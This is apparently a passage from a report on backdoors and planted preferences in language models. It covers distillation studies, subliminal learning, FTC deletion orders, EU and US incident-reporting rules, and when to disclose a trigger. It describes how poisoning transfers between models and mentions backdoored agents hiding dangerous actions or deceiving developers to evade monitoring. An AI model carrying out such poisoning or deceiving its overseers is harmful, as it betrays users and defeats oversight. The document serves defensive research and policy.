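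| Student | Trained on the teacher's text | Trained on the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Before distillation, the students refused at most 1.5% of these requests. The table shows the trigger that transferred best of the four tested, so other backdoors may pass on less often. A downloadable teacher is riskier in this respect than a hosted one, because usually only someone who has the teacher's files can get its full probabilities.

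A student model trained only on a teacher's text can inherit a backdoor if some of the prompts contain the trigger, which could happen if a developer collects prompts from the same poisoned websites. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 prompts, 150 of which ended with a trigger that made the teacher refuse. Students that learned from both the teacher's text and its probabilities refused 95% to 97% of new prompts ending with the trigger. In one of the three model families, students that saw only the text still refused 62%.

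Sumit and colleagues also trained students without the teacher. They used the same prompts, pairing the 150 triggered ones with the refusal and the rest with human-written answers. In two of the three model families, these students refused 87% to 93% of triggered prompts. A developer who replaces a poisoned teacher but keeps the old training examples may therefore produce another backdoored student.

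The position where the trigger works can also change from teacher to student. Some teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in a request, but their students responded only when it came at the end. A tester who put it elsewhere would have wrongly cleared those students. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing teacher and student on the same inputs, with the trigger in several positions.

### Preferences that pass through harmless text

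A planted preference may be harder to contain than a backdoor, because it can affect all of a model's answers. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reported an extreme case called subliminal learning. For example, a student model could pick up a teacher model's preference for owls by training on lists the teacher wrote that contained only numbers.

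Subliminal learning seems to be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When the model's standard instruction preceded each conversation in training and testing, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 8.9% before training. Using a different instruction in both raised this to 97.9%. When they trained with the standard instruction but tested without it, the figure was only about 13%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set.

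Ordinary text carries a preference from one model to another more reliably than numbers do. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, told a Gemma 3 model to love a particular subject, such as Ronald Reagan, and to answer 52,000 everyday requests briefly. They deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the subject and trained GPT-4.1, a model from another company, on the rest. It named Reagan as its favourite in about 80% of tests. Filtering the data with exact knowledge of what to look for reduced this to 64%, and paraphrasing every answer reduced it to 60%. None of the eleven defences they tried on the data worked consistently.

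But nearly all the training examples in that test came from the biased teacher. The effect depended on the share of such examples rather than their number, so mixing them with plenty of clean text should weaken it. A developer who finds a planted preference in a model should still trace the datasets that contain the model's answers and remove all of those answers, because a filter can't reliably pick out the harmful ones.

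### US orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models built on unlawfully obtained data. Its 2019 order against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica covered algorithms derived from data collected through a Facebook app, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. The 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, went further, covering "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users (Haislmaier and Sudentas, 2021). Under that wording, a model must be deleted even if such data was only a small part of its training set.

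Later cases followed the same pattern. Kohne's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms* describes a settlement that required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to pay $1.5 million and delete children's data and any algorithms derived from it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement* reports a similar proposed order over videos from Amazon's Ring cameras. Earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook keep what they built, and an FTC commissioner quoted in JOLT Digest called the change an "important course correction".

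These cases don't create a general duty to delete a poisoned model. They all concern companies accused of mishandling people's data, whereas a developer who collects poisoned data from a public website is usually the attacker's victim. The cases are more relevant to corpora that contain private photographs or medical records. A deletion order binds only the company named in it, so it wouldn't remove copies that other people had downloaded. A company that kept advertising a model as safe after finding a backdoor might violate the same law's ban on deceptive practices, but none of these cases addressed that.

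### What counts as a reportable incident?

The EU AI Act (2024) requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date and to inform companies that build on their models about the models' abilities and limits. A known backdoor seems to belong in that information, although the article on these duties doesn't mention backdoors. Most open-source models are exempt from these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category.

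Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Poison that has caused none of these is not a serious incident, but the duty to reduce systemic risks could still require the provider to act on it.

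California and New York use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. It covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. (Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.)
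- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last situation can arise without harm, and few backdoors would qualify. A backdoor that makes an agent hide dangerous actions from its developer might, but one that makes a model write gibberish or favour a product does not. The definition also excludes behaviour that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A developer who finds a backdoor of the first kind by testing the trigger may therefore not have to report it, but may have to if the same behaviour appears in ordinary use.

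| Law | Models covered by incident reporting | Deadline | Is late-found poison with no known harm reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Without undue delay | No |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | 15 days after discovery | Only if the model deceives its developer as described above |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | Same as in California |

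Both states also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadline applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident, so a backdoor that could kill someone but hasn't yet doesn't trigger it by itself.

The thresholds exclude most models. The 13-billion-parameter model in the retraining example took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, which is 1/5,000 of the two states' threshold. California encourages developers of smaller models to report critical safety incidents anyway.

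For models above the threshold, both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer who has found a dangerous backdoor could break this rule by continuing to describe the risk as low. In New York, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million can be liable for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Users may not learn of an incident even after it is reported. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires a report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The report doesn't have to include instructions for users to check their own copies. Both states exempt these reports from public records laws and publish only anonymised summaries once a year. Members of the public can also submit reports, so an outside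 researcher can report an incident if a developer ignores a warning.

### What users need to know

Users need enough information to work out whether their copy is affected and what to do about it. A notice for an invented model might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | Versions 2.0 to 2.3, including compressed files, with a hash of each; version 1.9 had not yet seen the poisoned source |
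| Evidence | The developer found 312 poisoned documents and may have missed others. The backdoor worked on 94% of 1,000 prompts with the trigger and 0.1% of the same prompts without it |
| Test | A set of prompts with the real trigger in several positions, similar false triggers, and the expected results |
| Interim protection | Return to version 1.9, or block the trigger and turn off the agent's access to email and payments |
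| Derived models | Repeat the test on any model fine-tuned, merged or distilled from an affected version, and keep affected models' answers out of training data |
| Next update | A date, even if the investigation won't be finished by then |

Hashes help users identify renamed copies, such as those of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The success rate without the trigger helps users judge whether a few strange answers in their own logs are signs of the poisoning. The notice should also state what the developer hasn't tested. If it says only that the developer has fixed the problem, companies using a fine-tuned version will probably assume that theirs is fixed too.

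The developer should leave the notice at the model's old address instead of deleting the page. Hosting sites could show the same notice on the pages of known copies and derived models. Download software could read a simple status field and warn the user before installing the model.

### When to publish the trigger

When researchers privately warn a software maker about a flaw, they often set a date for publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days after reporting a flaw, but only seven if attackers are already using it. The delay gives the maker time to write a fix, which many users then receive automatically.

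There is a similar case for keeping a trigger secret at first. The attacker already knows it, but publishing it could let anyone else use it against every unprotected copy of the model. A short delay lets hosting companies install filters and search their logs. The delay matters most for agents that can move money or delete files. If the trigger only makes a model switch languages, publishing it immediately does little harm and lets everyone test for it.

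The argument for a long delay before disclosure is weaker than with software. Downloaded models rarely update automatically, so many copies will still be vulnerable after 90 days, and retraining a large model may take longer than that. Users who don't know the trigger can't test their models for it or block it, while the attacker can keep using it. The trigger may not stay secret either, because a developer would have to share it with many companies, and anyone with the old corpus may be able to find the poisoned documents.

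Publishing a hash of the trigger looks like a compromise, since a filter could then check prompts without containing the trigger itself. But if the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are only

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

possible combinations. A computer that tries ten billion a second would get through them all in about three and a half hours. A deliberately slow hash would take longer to crack, but it would also slow down the filter, and no hash would catch variations on the trigger that also work.

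The developer should immediately announce which versions have a backdoor and how to limit the damage, but at first share the trigger only privately, with hosting companies and major users. A week or two should be enough for them to install filters. The developer should then publish the trigger even if the retrained model isn't ready, and sooner if logs show that someone is already using the trigger.
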